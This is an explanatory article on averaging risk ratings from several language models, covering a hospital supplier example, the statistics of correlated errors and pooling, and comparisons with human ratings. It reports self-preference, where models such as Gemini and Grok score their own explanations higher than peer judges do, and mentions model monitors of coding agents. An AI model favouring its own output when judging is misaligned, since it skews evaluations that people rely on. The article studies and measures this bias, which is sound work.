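# Averaging risk ratings from several language models

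## How language models rate risk and how their scores are averaged

An automated risk rating is a number that a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, assigns to a case to show how dangerous, likely or severe something is. Researchers have tried such ratings for vetting a company's business partners, finding the worst mistakes made by AI coding programs, and spotting requests that hide a harmful purpose. Different models often rate the same case differently, so a common remedy is to average the ratings of several models.

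Suppose a hospital wants to give a software supplier access to its patient records and has the supplier fill in a security questionnaire. Most of the answers look sound, but nobody has tested the supplier's backups for fourteen months, and two former employees still have working accounts. The hospital asks five models, A to E, to rate the risk from 0 (low) to 10 (high), and a human reviews any supplier whose average score is 6 or more. The models return 3, 5, 6, 6 and 8. The average is 5.6, so nobody reviews this supplier, although three of the five scores would each have been high enough to trigger a review.

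### The parts of a rating

The case is the material the model has to assess, here the completed questionnaire. The scale may run from 0 to 10, have five levels from "negligible" to "critical", or be a probability, such as the chance of a data breach within a year. Probabilities have the advantage that comparing them with outcomes over many cases shows whether they were about right, while nothing that later happens to the supplier can show that "6" was the correct number. Averaging also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, and there is little reason to assume equal steps on a scale with five verbal levels.

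A rubric is the text that defines each score for the model. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), a test of models that check the work of AI coding programs, uses a rubric from 1 ("no issue") to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm to an organisation). The score for a leaked password can depend on how far the damage could spread, and the score for a deletion on whether anyone can undo it. The cut-off is the score that triggers a response, such as a review. Apollo Research prefers a scale to a yes or no answer partly because it lets the user choose the cut-off. A hospital that is more worried about a breach than about extra reviews could lower its cut-off from 6 to 5.

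A score depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, and the rule for turning the reply into a number. A rater is therefore one model with one prompt and one scoring rule, and changing the prompt makes a new rater even if the model stays the same. Many papers call a rater a "judge". A panel, or "jury" in some papers, is a group of raters that score the same cases and have their scores combined. The averaged score is the arithmetic mean of the panel's scores for one case. The spread is how far apart those scores are. The supplier's scores have a range of 5 points, from 3 to 8, and a standard deviation of about 1.6.

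To check whether 5.6 is a good rating, the hospital still needs a reference rating, which can be a human judgement, an official score or an observed outcome. For example, its own auditors might visit the supplier and rate it 6.

### Why the scores differ

Some of the difference is chance. Given the same questionnaire five times, model C might return 6, 7, 5, 6 and 6. Four of those scores would send the supplier to a reviewer and one would let it through. Lau explains in *Same Input, Different Scores* (2026) that a language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and then picks a piece, so a single score is one draw from a distribution. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most probable choice. At temperature 0 the output should be the same every time, but some variation remains. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tentatively attributes this to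 rounding in the computer's arithmetic and to the way servers process requests in batches. The amount of variation differs from model to model, according to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026).

Other differences survive any number of runs. Suppose the auditors have also rated a payroll firm and a courier, and models A and B have scored all three companies:

| Case | Auditors (reference) | Model A | Model B |
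|---|---|---|---|
| Records supplier | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Payroll firm | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Courier | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Model A has an offset of −3, where an offset is a steady tendency to score higher or lower than a stated reference. It ranks the companies in the same order as the auditors, so its correlation with them is perfect, but its scores would never trigger a review of the records supplier. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of models as essay markers, calls this tendency severity and warns that correlation cannot detect it. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) also separates agreement on the order of cases from agreement on their level, because raters with similar orderings can place very different shares of cases above a cut-off.

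An offset is comparatively easy to correct by recalibration, which means adjusting a rater's scores or its cut-off using a small set of cases whose reference ratings are known. In this example, those cases are the payroll firm and the courier. Model A scored both 3 points too low, so the hospital can either add 3 to A's score for the records supplier or keep the score and give A a cut-off of 3. With the corrected score, the panel's scores are 6, 5, 6, 6 and 8, and the average rises to 6.2, so the supplier now goes to a reviewer. Two cases are far too few outside an example; Sunkavalli recommends 30 to 100 for essays.

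This correction does not work for model B. Its mean over the three companies equals the auditors' mean, so its offset is zero, but it ranks the payroll firm as the riskiest, while the auditors rank the records supplier first. Adding a constant to all of B's scores would not change their order. B may give more weight than the auditors to the number of people a breach would affect and less to the two open accounts, or it may have misread an answer. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

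Human experts differ in the same three ways, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein have named. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, illustrates each of them. A radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days shows occasion noise, which corresponds to chance variation between runs. Judges who differ in average severity show level noise, which corresponds to offsets. Underwriters who disagree about the price of a particular policy show pattern noise, which corresponds to the disagreement between model B and the auditors.

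Dependability is the share of variation in scores across a set of cases that reflects real differences between the cases rather than the choice of rater. It runs from 0 to 1. If models A to E gave every company the same row of scores, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 8, dependability would be 0, because a company's score would depend entirely on which model rated it. If the five models agreed on every company's score but the companies differed from each other, it would be 1. Sunkavalli uses the word more narrowly to mean how well one model reproduces its own scores.

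### The procedure

The hospital first chooses its models, preferably from different developers, because models from one family tend to have correlated errors, meaning they are wrong on the same cases. Five near-copies of one model therefore provide little more information than one of them. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters that would provide as much information as the actual panel. For a panel of five models, it can be well below five. A short trial at this stage also helps. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, first gave their models questionnaires with every answer "yes", every answer "no", and two mixtures, to check that the ratings responded sensibly.

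The prompt and the scale have to be the same for every model. Pinto and colleagues' prompt tells the model to act as a security analyst at a medium-sized company and asks for a rating from 0 to 10. It then gives eighteen questions, one for each item in a widely used list of security controls, with a partner company's answers. If a prompt doesn't say whether to use whole numbers or fractions, models may choose differently, as they did in *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025). The hospital should also record the exact version of each model, because a provider can replace or withdraw one at any time. Sunkavalli advises rescoring a fixed set of cases at intervals to catch such changes.

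Each model then scores each case several times, using a new conversation for each score so that earlier suppliers and scores cannot influence it. Pinto and colleagues used five independent conversations per model. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion when a rubric has several, so that polished writing does not raise the score for accuracy. Somebody also has to check that the software reads the replies correctly. Lau describes replies in the wrong format that produced false or invalid scores.

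With five runs for each of its five models, the hospital has 25 scores for the records supplier:

| Model | Five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 2, 4 | 3 |
| B | 5, 5, 4, 6, 5 | 5 |
| C | 6, 7, 5, 6, 6 | 6 |
| D | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| E | 8, 9, 8, 7, 8 | 8 |

The first average is over each model's own scores, and it estimates that model's expected score, which is the sum of each possible score times its probability. If model C gives a 5 with probability 0.2, a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.2, its expected score is 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 6. Five runs give only a rough estimate of those probabilities. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) draws about a hundred samples per input to estimate such probabilities.

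The second average runs across the models. *SRD-GUARD* (2026), a system for exposing hidden intent in requests to language models, does this in its simplest form: four models score a request, and the joint risk score is the sum of their scores divided by four. For M models with R runs each, where $s_{m,r}$ is the score from run r of model m, the whole calculation is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}s_{m,r}\right)$$

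When every model has the same number of runs, averaging all 25 scores together gives the same 5.6 as averaging within each model first. The results can differ when the numbers of runs are unequal. If model A had run ten times with a mean of 3, and the other four models once each with scores of 5, 6, 6 and 8, pooling all fourteen scores would give about 3.9, because ten of them would come from model A. Averaging within each model first gives every model equal weight, so the result would still be 5.6.

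Finally, the hospital compares the average score of 5.6 with its cut-off of 6, and the supplier passes because its score is lower. The supplier would have failed if the hospital had rounded the average to the nearest whole number or used the median (the middle score), since both give 6. The hospital should therefore choose its rule before seeing the scores, because otherwise it could choose the rule that gives the result it wants.

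### Why more runs of one model are no substitute

Calling one model 25 times is simpler than maintaining contracts with several developers and produces a steady average, but it doesn't remove the model's bias. Sunkavalli says of repeated calls that "replication sharpens a biased number". More runs of model A, for example, bring its average closer to 3, while the auditors' rating stays at 6. An interview published by Thought Economics makes the general point with the measurement of a line: enough independent measurements remove the noise and leave only the bias.

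Agreement between the runs is also poor evidence that the score is right. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) notes that such figures describe repeated outputs of one configured system, not agreement among independent raters. Model D returned 6 five times in a row, but it would have looked just as reliable if it had returned 2 each time.

Different models can err in different directions, so averaging their scores can cancel part of the error. Compared with the auditors' rating of 6, the five models' scores are off by −3, −1, 0, 0 and +2, and their average is off by only −0.4. Apollo Research gives this partial cancelling as its reason for preferring a second model to a second call of the first. Errors cancel only to the extent that they point in different directions. If the auditors had rated the supplier 9, all five scores would have been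 too low, and so would any average of them, because a mean cannot lie outside the range of the scores. Averaging cannot remove this kind of shared bias, in which every model errs in the same direction.

### What users hope to gain, and what it costs

Most people who average ratings do so to keep one model's quirks from deciding a case. *SRD-GUARD* gives this reason for using four scorers, and *OutSafe-Bench* (2025) gives much the same reason, though it weights its models by past reliability instead of counting them equally. In the hospital's panel, each model's rating counts for a fifth of the average, so A's error of 3 points moves the average by 0.6, which is still enough to change the outcome in a case this close to the cut-off.

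Users worry about self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text it wrote itself. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the known problems of model judges, and the Google guidance that Lagonsin reports extends the concern to models from the same family. It matters whenever the case contains machine-written text. If the supplier drafted its answers with model A's help, self-preference might explain part of A's mild score of 3. A mixed panel reduces the effect to a fifth, or to two fifths if model B comes from the same developer.

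Users also want scores that stay the same from one run to the next. Lau points out that companies use model scores to route customer queries and sort complaints, so if a score changes between runs, identical customers get different treatment. An average of 25 scores will usually change less between runs than a single score. But averages are comparable only while the panel of models stays the same. If the provider of model A withdrew it, the supplier's average would rise from 5.6 to 6.25; if model E were withdrawn instead, the average would fall to 5.

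Averaging the scores loses information about how much the models disagree. Scores of 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6 also average 5.6, but they would come from five models that roughly agree the supplier is borderline. In the hospital's panel, one model rated the risk as low and another rated it as serious. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a similar loss when researchers reduce several people's ratings to one label. The hospital can keep some of this information by recording the range next to the average, as "5.6, range 3 to 8". It would still have to read the models' explanations to learn whether E's 8 was about the two open accounts and whether A had taken them into account.

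## What averaging can and cannot remove in theory

The hospital's average came within 0.4 points of the auditors' rating because some of its models rated too low and one rated too high. Whether another panel would do as well depends mostly on how much its raters' errors have in common. Statisticians worked out the arithmetic decades ago for human forecasters and small neural networks, and it applies to language models too because it doesn't depend on who or what produces the scores.

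### How quickly chance error shrinks

Suppose the hospital has corrected every rater's offset, so that each rater's errors (its scores minus the reference ratings) average zero over many suppliers. The errors still vary from one supplier to the next. Their variance, s², is the average of their squares, and we assume it is the same for all n raters. We also assume that the errors of any two raters have the same correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

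The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. With n raters there are n variances of s² each, and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each, since every pair counts twice. The mean is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{ns^2+n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2}=\frac{s^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}=rs^2+\frac{(1-r)s^2}{n}$$

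If r is 0, the variance is s²/n, so five raters cut it to a fifth. If r is above 0, only the last term shrinks as the panel grows, and rs² stays the same. For example, if each rater's variance is 4, which means a typical error of 2 points, and the correlation is 0.4, averaging five raters reduces the variance to 2.08, nine to 1.87 and a hundred to 1.62, but no panel can reduce it below 1.6.

The effective number of raters follows directly. A panel of m independent raters would have a variance of s²/m, and setting this equal to the variance above gives

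$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Raters in the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.92 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 2.14 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.5 |

If a hospital's panel had three raters with a correlation of 0.4, halving the correlation to 0.2 would reduce the variance of the average rating exactly as much as tripling the panel to nine.

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), who asked in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* how much a decision maker learns from several sources whose errors are related. They called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". The bounds are low because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, as the bottom row of the table shows. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of r. A hospital that assumed 0.2 when r was actually 0.4 would count its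 nine raters as 3.46 independent opinions instead of 2.14.

### Correlated scores are not the same as correlated errors

The r in these formulas is a correlation between errors, so estimating it requires reference ratings. A correlation between scores is much easier to get, but it can be badly misleading. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites correlations between human experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Two excellent forecasters would also agree closely, simply because both would be right, so such figures don't prove that a second expert is a waste of money.

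Broomell and Budescu's own model helps separate the two. It treats a rating as a weighted average of cues, meaning facts about the case, plus some random noise. Imagine two new language models, F and G, that look at only two cues, the state of a supplier's backups and the number of accounts left open. The cues have the same scale and are unrelated across suppliers. F gives the backups two thirds of the weight and the accounts one third, G does the reverse, and neither adds any noise. Despite the opposite weights, their ratings have a correlation of 0.8. If the cues had a correlation of 0.5, as they might if careless suppliers tend to neglect both, the ratings would have a correlation of 0.93.

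Suppose the true risk depends equally on the backups and the accounts. Whenever F is too high, G is too low by the same amount, so their errors have a correlation of −1 and their average is exactly right for every supplier. Suppose instead that the true risk also depends on whether employees share passwords, which neither model uses. Then both scores leave out the same factor, and averaging them does not remove the resulting error. The correlation between the scores is 0.8 in both cases.

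Score correlations are still useful for a narrower question, which is how well the panel's average tracks the truth compared with a typical member. Broomell and Budescu give a formula by the psychologist Robin Hogarth for this. If v is the average correlation between a single rater's scores and the truth, and q is the average correlation between the raters' scores, the correlation between the panel's average and the truth is

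$$\frac{v\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)q}}$$

In one of their examples, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. By Hogarth's formula, the average forecast's correlation with the actual number would be 1.26 times that of a typical manager's forecast. Adding more similar managers could not raise that ratio above 1.29.

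Hogarth's formula can also guide the choice of raters for a panel. Five raters with v = 0.60 and q = 0.70 reach a correlation of 0.69 with the truth. Replacing some of them with better raters, so that v rises to 0.65, raises the correlation to 0.75, while using equally good but less similar raters, so that q falls to 0.50, raises it to 0.77. A hospital that picks the five models with the best individual records may therefore end up with a worse panel than one that includes a slightly weaker model whose ratings differ more from the others. Rewording the prompt for a model already on the panel probably helps less than adding a different model. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found a similar pattern in people, with averaging across experts generally improving accuracy much more than averaging one expert's answers from several methods.

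### Bias that every rater shares

So far we have assumed that the hospital has corrected each rater's offset. If it hasn't, and every rater scores 2 points too low, the average is also 2 points too low, however many raters there are. When the offsets differ, the average is off by their mean, so the average of two raters with offsets of −3 and +1 would be 1 point too low.

For a shared bias of b, the expected squared error of the average is

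$$b^2+\frac{s^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

With a bias of −2, a variance of 2.25 and a correlation of 0.2, the expected squared error is 6.25 for one rater, 4.81 for five and 4.45 for an unlimited panel. The bias accounts for 4 of those 4.45 points. Removing the bias by recalibrating a single rater would reduce its expected squared error to 2.25, so one recalibrated model would do better than any number of models without recalibration, at least if the hospital has enough reference ratings to estimate the bias well.

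But recalibrating by a constant cannot remove the floor of rs², because the errors behind it make ratings too high for some suppliers and too low for others.

### What the spread reveals about the error

The formulas above describe averages over many cases and need an estimate of r. Another relation holds exactly for any single case and needs no assumptions about correlation. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived it for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* and noted that it holds for any other kind of predictor.

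Let t be the reference rating, x one rater's score and x̄ the panel's average. The rater's error, x − t, is the sum of its distance from the average, x − x̄, and the average's own error, x̄ − t. Squaring that sum produces the two squares and a cross term, 2(x − x̄)(x̄ − t). Over the whole panel the cross terms cancel, because distances from an average always add up to zero. What remains, after rearranging, is

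$$(\bar{x}-t)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-t)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

In words, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the raters minus the variance of their scores.

Two items from the partner questionnaire that Pinto and colleagues gave to five models and fifty professionals show how differently averaging can turn out. In the first, the partner has an inventory of about 85% of its software and updates it by hand. In the second, it has an inventory of nearly all its hardware. The models are listed in the order ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Llama, Claude and Gemini.

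| | Software inventory | Hardware inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the five models | 5.3, 3.4, 3.6, 3.2, 5.8 | 1.6, 0.6, 1.8, 1.0, 0.9 |
| Mean human rating | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Average of the five models | 4.26 | 1.18 |
| Average squared error of the models | 2.69 | 6.55 |
| Variance of the models' scores | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Squared error of the average | 1.54 | 6.35 |

On the software item, averaging removes 43% of the squared error (2.69 − 1.15 = 1.54). Two models scored close to the human mean and three scored about 2 points too low, so the variance subtracted was large. On the hardware item, averaging removes 3% (6.55 − 0.20 = 6.35), because all five models scored between 1.9 and 3.1 points too low and the variance was small.

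Much of the 43% comes from squaring the errors, which gives large misses extra weight. Without squaring, the models missed the human mean on the software item by 1.36 points on average, and their average score missed it by 1.24. On the hardware item, both figures are 2.52. Whenever every score lies on the same side of the reference, the average score's error equals the models' average error. Averaging then protects the hospital from the worst model, but it gets no closer to the reference than a randomly picked model would on average.

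Since a variance is never negative, the squared error of the average rating can't be larger than the raters' average squared error. It can easily be larger than the best rater's, though. ChatGPT was off by 0.2 on the software item, for a squared error of 0.04, compared with 1.54 for the panel's average. On both items the average beat three of the models and lost to two. It is hard to know beforehand which model will be best, and here it was ChatGPT on the software item and Llama on the other.

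Equal weights are inefficient when one rater is reliably better. If two unbiased, independent raters have error variances of 1 and 9, their simple average has an error variance of 2.5, which is worse than using the better rater alone. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would reduce the variance to 0.9. Krogh and Vedelsby show that the best weight for an ensemble member can be zero if it is poor enough or too similar to the rest. But choosing good weights requires good estimates of each rater's errors, which a hospital with only a handful of audited suppliers doesn't have.

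The identity also gives a lower bound on the raters' error without a reference rating. Because the squared error of the average can't be negative, the raters' average squared error is at least as large as the variance of their scores. The hospital's five scores for the records supplier were 3, 5, 6, 6 and 8, which have a variance of 2.64. The models' root-mean-square error was therefore at least 1.6 points, whatever the supplier's true risk. But a low variance doesn't show that the error is small. On the hardware item, the models nearly agreed and were all far from the human mean.

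### Majority votes

Three of the hospital's five models scored the records supplier at 6 or more, so a majority vote would have sent it to a reviewer, although the average let it through. The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and their votes are independent given the correct answer. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, that chance approaches 0.

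If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of nine 90%. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, so a vote among raters who are usually wrong is worse than asking one of them.

Independence is the hard condition to meet. Suppose four fifths of suppliers are straightforward, and each model judges them correctly with probability 0.8. The rest have a flaw that the questionnaire tends to disguise, and each model judges them correctly with probability 0.3. A single model is right 70% of the time overall. If the votes are independent only within each group of suppliers, a majority of nine is right 80% of the time, instead of the 90% that full independence would give, and adding more models doesn't meaningfully improve on that. On the disguised suppliers, which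 may well be the ones the hospital most needs to catch, the majority of nine is wrong 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a single model.

### Verbal scales and products of scores

Broomell and Budescu restrict their model to interval scales, which have equal steps. Verbal levels may not have equal steps, and the numbers assigned to them can decide which case comes out as riskier. If three models rate one supplier 3, 3 and 4 and another 2, 2 and 5, the averages are 3.33 and 3, so the first supplier looks riskier. But if each level stands for a loss ten times as large as the level below it, starting at 1,000 dollars for level 1, the average losses are 400,000 dollars for the first supplier and 3.34 million for the second, which reverses the order. The median doesn't have this problem with an odd number of raters, because changing the levels' values while keeping their order doesn't change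 which rating is in the middle. It ranks the first supplier as riskier either way, but it does so by ignoring the one critical rating. A better remedy is to define the levels by amounts of money or numbers of patients, and to average those.

Many risk matrices multiply a likelihood score by a severity score, and averaging the models' scores before multiplying can give a different result from averaging their products. Suppose one model gives a supplier a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5, and another gives a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 1. Each product is 5, so the average product is 5. Averaging first gives a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 3, for a product of 9. A hospital that reviews every supplier with a product of 8 or more would review this one only if it averaged the scores before multiplying.

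The average product always equals the product of the averages plus the covariance between the two scores, which here is −4. If the models had instead given (1, 1) and (5, 5), the covariance would be +4 and the average product would be 13, but the product of the averages would still be 9.

Multiplying first is safer when the models are rating different scenarios. In the example, one model rates a rare disaster and the other a frequent nuisance, and averaging first gives a 9, which describes a fairly likely, fairly serious event that neither model rated. Averaging first makes more sense if the models are rating the same scenario and their scores differ only through unrelated random errors, because it smooths each score before the multiplication. Neither order fixes the scale, which gives a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same 5 only because of how somebody numbered the levels.

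### Arithmetic and geometric averages of probabilities

Probabilities have a proper scale, but it is still not obvious how to average them. Suppose three models put the chance of a data breach within a year at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The arithmetic mean is 0.037. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is 0.01. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys and criticises the literature on opinion pooling, where the rules based on these means are called the linear pool and the logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool also takes the geometric mean of the chances of no breach and rescales the two results to add up to 1, which here changes 0.01 to 0.0103.

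The argument for the arithmetic mean applies when the hospital thinks that one of the three models is right but has no idea which. The chance of a breach is then the mean of the three estimates, 0.037. If a breach would cost 10 million dollars, the expected loss is 370,000 dollars, whereas using the geometric mean would give about 100,000 dollars.

The arithmetic mean also stays consistent when someone splits an event into parts. Suppose two models each give a 5% chance of a breach, but one divides it into 1% through the backups and 4% through the open accounts, while the other does the reverse. The arithmetic means of the parts are 2.5% each and add up to 5%. The geometric means are 2% each and add up to 4%, which neither model gave. The geometric mean is also zero whenever any model returns a probability of zero.

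The arithmetic mean, on the other hand, depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. In the example, 0.1 makes up nine tenths of the total, and lowering the smallest estimate from 0.001 to 0.000001 would hardly change the mean. The geometric mean treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally large mistakes. This suits small probabilities, where raters often disagree by factors of ten.

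The logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether the probabilities are updated on new evidence before or after pooling, provided every model treats the evidence as equally strong. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose the hospital learns of a stolen password, and all three models estimate that such a theft is eleven times as likely at a supplier that will have a breach as at one that won't. If each model updates its probability and the hospital then takes the arithmetic mean, the result is 0.22. If the hospital averages first and updates the average, the result is 0.30. The logarithmic pool gives 0.10 in either order.

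Genest showed that only a rule that ignores every opinion except one satisfies two intuitively appealing axioms of group rationality, so no rule has all the attractive properties. There is also a mathematical argument for matching the rule to the way the hospital measures error. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity holds for the arithmetic mean and squared error. *Combining Predictors* describes a counterpart for the logarithmic pool, in which the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, replaces squared error.

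Later work in risk analysis treats the choice more as a matter of design. *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) discusses several methods and the practical issues of setting up a combination process. For the hospital, the arithmetic mean is the natural choice if it will multiply the probability by a cost, as long as someone checks why one model gave 0.1. If that model gives 0.1 whenever it is uncertain, the average mostly reflects that default.

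Neither mean can add up separate pieces of evidence, because an average can't exceed its highest member. Suppose that 1% of suppliers have a breach in a given year, and two models, each with separate evidence about this supplier, both put its risk at 10%. Either mean is then 10%. But each model has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 11, so if the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds should rise by a factor of 121, which puts the probability at 55%. With a panel of language models that have all read the same questionnaire, the usual danger is overcounting evidence, because multiplying the odds would count the same fourteen months without a backup test once for every model.

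## Comparisons of model ratings with human risk ratings

In the example, the hospital calls model A's score of 3 an error because its auditors gave the supplier a 6. Researchers who test language models as raters mostly do the same on a larger scale. They ask people with relevant experience to score the same cases and use the average of their scores as the reference rating. The comparison shows how far the models' average is from the human average and in which direction, but any error in the human average also distorts the result.

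### Level and order

Pinto and colleagues asked five models and fifty professionals to rate a fictitious partner company's 18 answers from 0 to 10. The answers included the two inventory items in the last section. The models' average rating over all 18 answers was 1.94, and the professionals' was 3.60.

Five models each scored 18 answers. Of the 90 scores, 85 are below the human mean for that answer, two equal it and three are above it. The averaged score is below the human mean on all 18 answers. Because nearly all the scores differ from the human mean in the same direction, averaging can't reduce the error much. By the error identity, it removes 11% of the models' mean squared error.

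| Rater | Mean score | Offset from human mean | Correlation with human means | Typical miss without the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.92 | −0.68 | 0.817 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 1.50 | −2.10 | 0.706 | 0.67 |
| Llama | 1.87 | −1.73 | 0.801 | 0.40 |
| Claude | 1.73 | −1.87 | 0.630 | 0.65 |
| Gemini | 1.69 | −1.91 | 0.858 | 0.82 |
| Average of the five | 1.94 | −1.66 | 0.814 | 0.52 |

The offsets and the last column are calculated from the scores that Pinto and colleagues published. The last column is the root-mean-square error that would remain if the hospital added a constant to each rater's scores to raise their mean to 3.60.

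The paper reports 0.814 as the five models' mean correlation with the average human ratings, but their five correlations average 0.76. Correlating the models' averaged scores with the average human ratings gives 0.814, so averaging improved the ordering compared with a typical model. Gemini and ChatGPT each did slightly better alone. Adding more models of the same kind would add almost nothing, because the five models' scores correlate at roughly 0.86 with one another. At that level, Hogarth's formula gives a correlation with the average human ratings of only about 0.82, even for an unlimited number of models.

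All of these correlations depend heavily on one answer, the incomplete software inventory. The professionals gave it a mean rating of 5.5, while their means for the other 17 answers lie between 2.9 and 4.5. Without that answer, the averaged score's correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.66.

The panel's average is less accurate than ChatGPT alone at estimating the level of risk. It misses the human mean by 1.66 points on average, compared with 0.71 for ChatGPT. The models' shared offset accounts for 91% of the panel's squared error, which suggests that recalibration would help far more than adding a sixth model. Recalibration would reduce the panel's typical miss to 0.52 points. But the human means vary so little between answers that a rater who gave every answer 3.6 would typically miss by 0.60. By this measure, the recalibrated panel is only slightly better than a constant rating, and DeepSeek,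 Claude and Gemini are worse.

Gemini has the highest correlation of the five, but its scores run from 0.5 to 5.8, roughly twice the range of the human means. Adding a constant therefore leaves its scores too low on the safe answers and too high on the risky ones. If the hospital also shrank the range of the scores, Gemini's typical miss would fall to 0.31 and the panel's to 0.35. These figures slightly overstate the models' accuracy because they come from fitting and testing the correction on the same 18 answers.

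With the offsets removed, the average still has about two thirds of the squared error of a typical model, so the five models are equivalent to about one and a half independent raters.

Pinto and colleagues suggest that the models understand external threats better than internal ones, because the gap was small for supplier management (0.86 points) and largest for the hardware inventory (2.52). However, the smallest gap, 0.28 points, was for staff awareness training, which is also internal. Another explanation fits the scores at least as well. People who have read many such questionnaires may doubt a company's description of itself, while the models may accept it. When the company admits a limit, such as yearly training or an incomplete software list, the models' average mostly rises above 2. When it describes only good practice, the models give about 1 to 2 and the professionals still give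 3 or more. The experiment can't settle whether the professionals' doubt is justified, because there is no company to inspect.

### The mean of the other models as a reference

One alternative to expensive human ratings is to check each model against the rest of the panel. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, tried this at the card company Visa's research arm and then compared the result with human experts. They used explanations of merchant risk. Card networks sort businesses into more than 800 categories, such as grocery stores or dating services, and some categories bring far more fraud and disputed payments than others. Five models each described five levels of risk, from very low to very high, and named three categories as examples of each level.

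The same five models then each scored all five sets of explanations, including their own, from 0 to 10 for accuracy, clarity, consistency, completeness and practical use. The scores therefore measure the quality of the reasoning rather than the level of risk. Twenty-six experts from a payment network scored the same texts without knowing which model had written them.

For each judge and text, Wang and colleagues subtract the mean of the other four judges' scores from the judge's own score. GPT-5.1 gave its own explanations 8.80, while the other four judges' scores averaged about 9.13, so GPT-5.1's deviation is −0.33. Including the judge's own score in the mean would pull the mean toward that score and shrink every deviation by a fifth, without changing any signs.

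| Author of the text | Experts | All five judges | The four other judges | The author itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.88 | 9.33 | 9.39 | 9.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 9.07 | 9.13 | 8.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 8.72 | 8.57 | 9.34 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 8.51 | 8.37 | 9.08 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.35 | 8.31 | 8.52 |

Gemini and Grok rated their own texts 0.77 and 0.71 points higher than the other judges did, and Perplexity rated its own 0.21 points higher. GPT-5.1 and Claude rated their own about 0.3 points lower. Most of that difference reflects general severity, because both also rated the other four models' texts lower than their peers did, Claude by 0.27 points on average and GPT-5.1 by 0.22. Wang and colleagues instead describe it as self-criticism and compare it with imposter syndrome. Gemini's and Grok's high ratings were mostly specific to their own texts,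 since they rated other models' texts only 0.14 points higher than their peers did.

Hiding the authors' names reduced the self-scoring deviations by about a quarter on average and reversed none of them. That doesn't rule out self-preference, because a model may favour its own style even when its name is hidden.

The panel's average ranks the five texts in the same order as the experts. Claude is the only single judge that does the same. But the panel's average is higher than the experts' mean for every text, by 0.46 points overall, and 23 of the 25 individual scores are also above the experts' mean. Self-preference explains little of this gap, which is still 0.42 points without the self-scores.

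The deviations from the other judges' mean can't reveal such a gap. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any text, these deviations add up to zero across the five judges, so some judges always look generous and others strict. The deviations would stay the same if all five judges added two points to every score.

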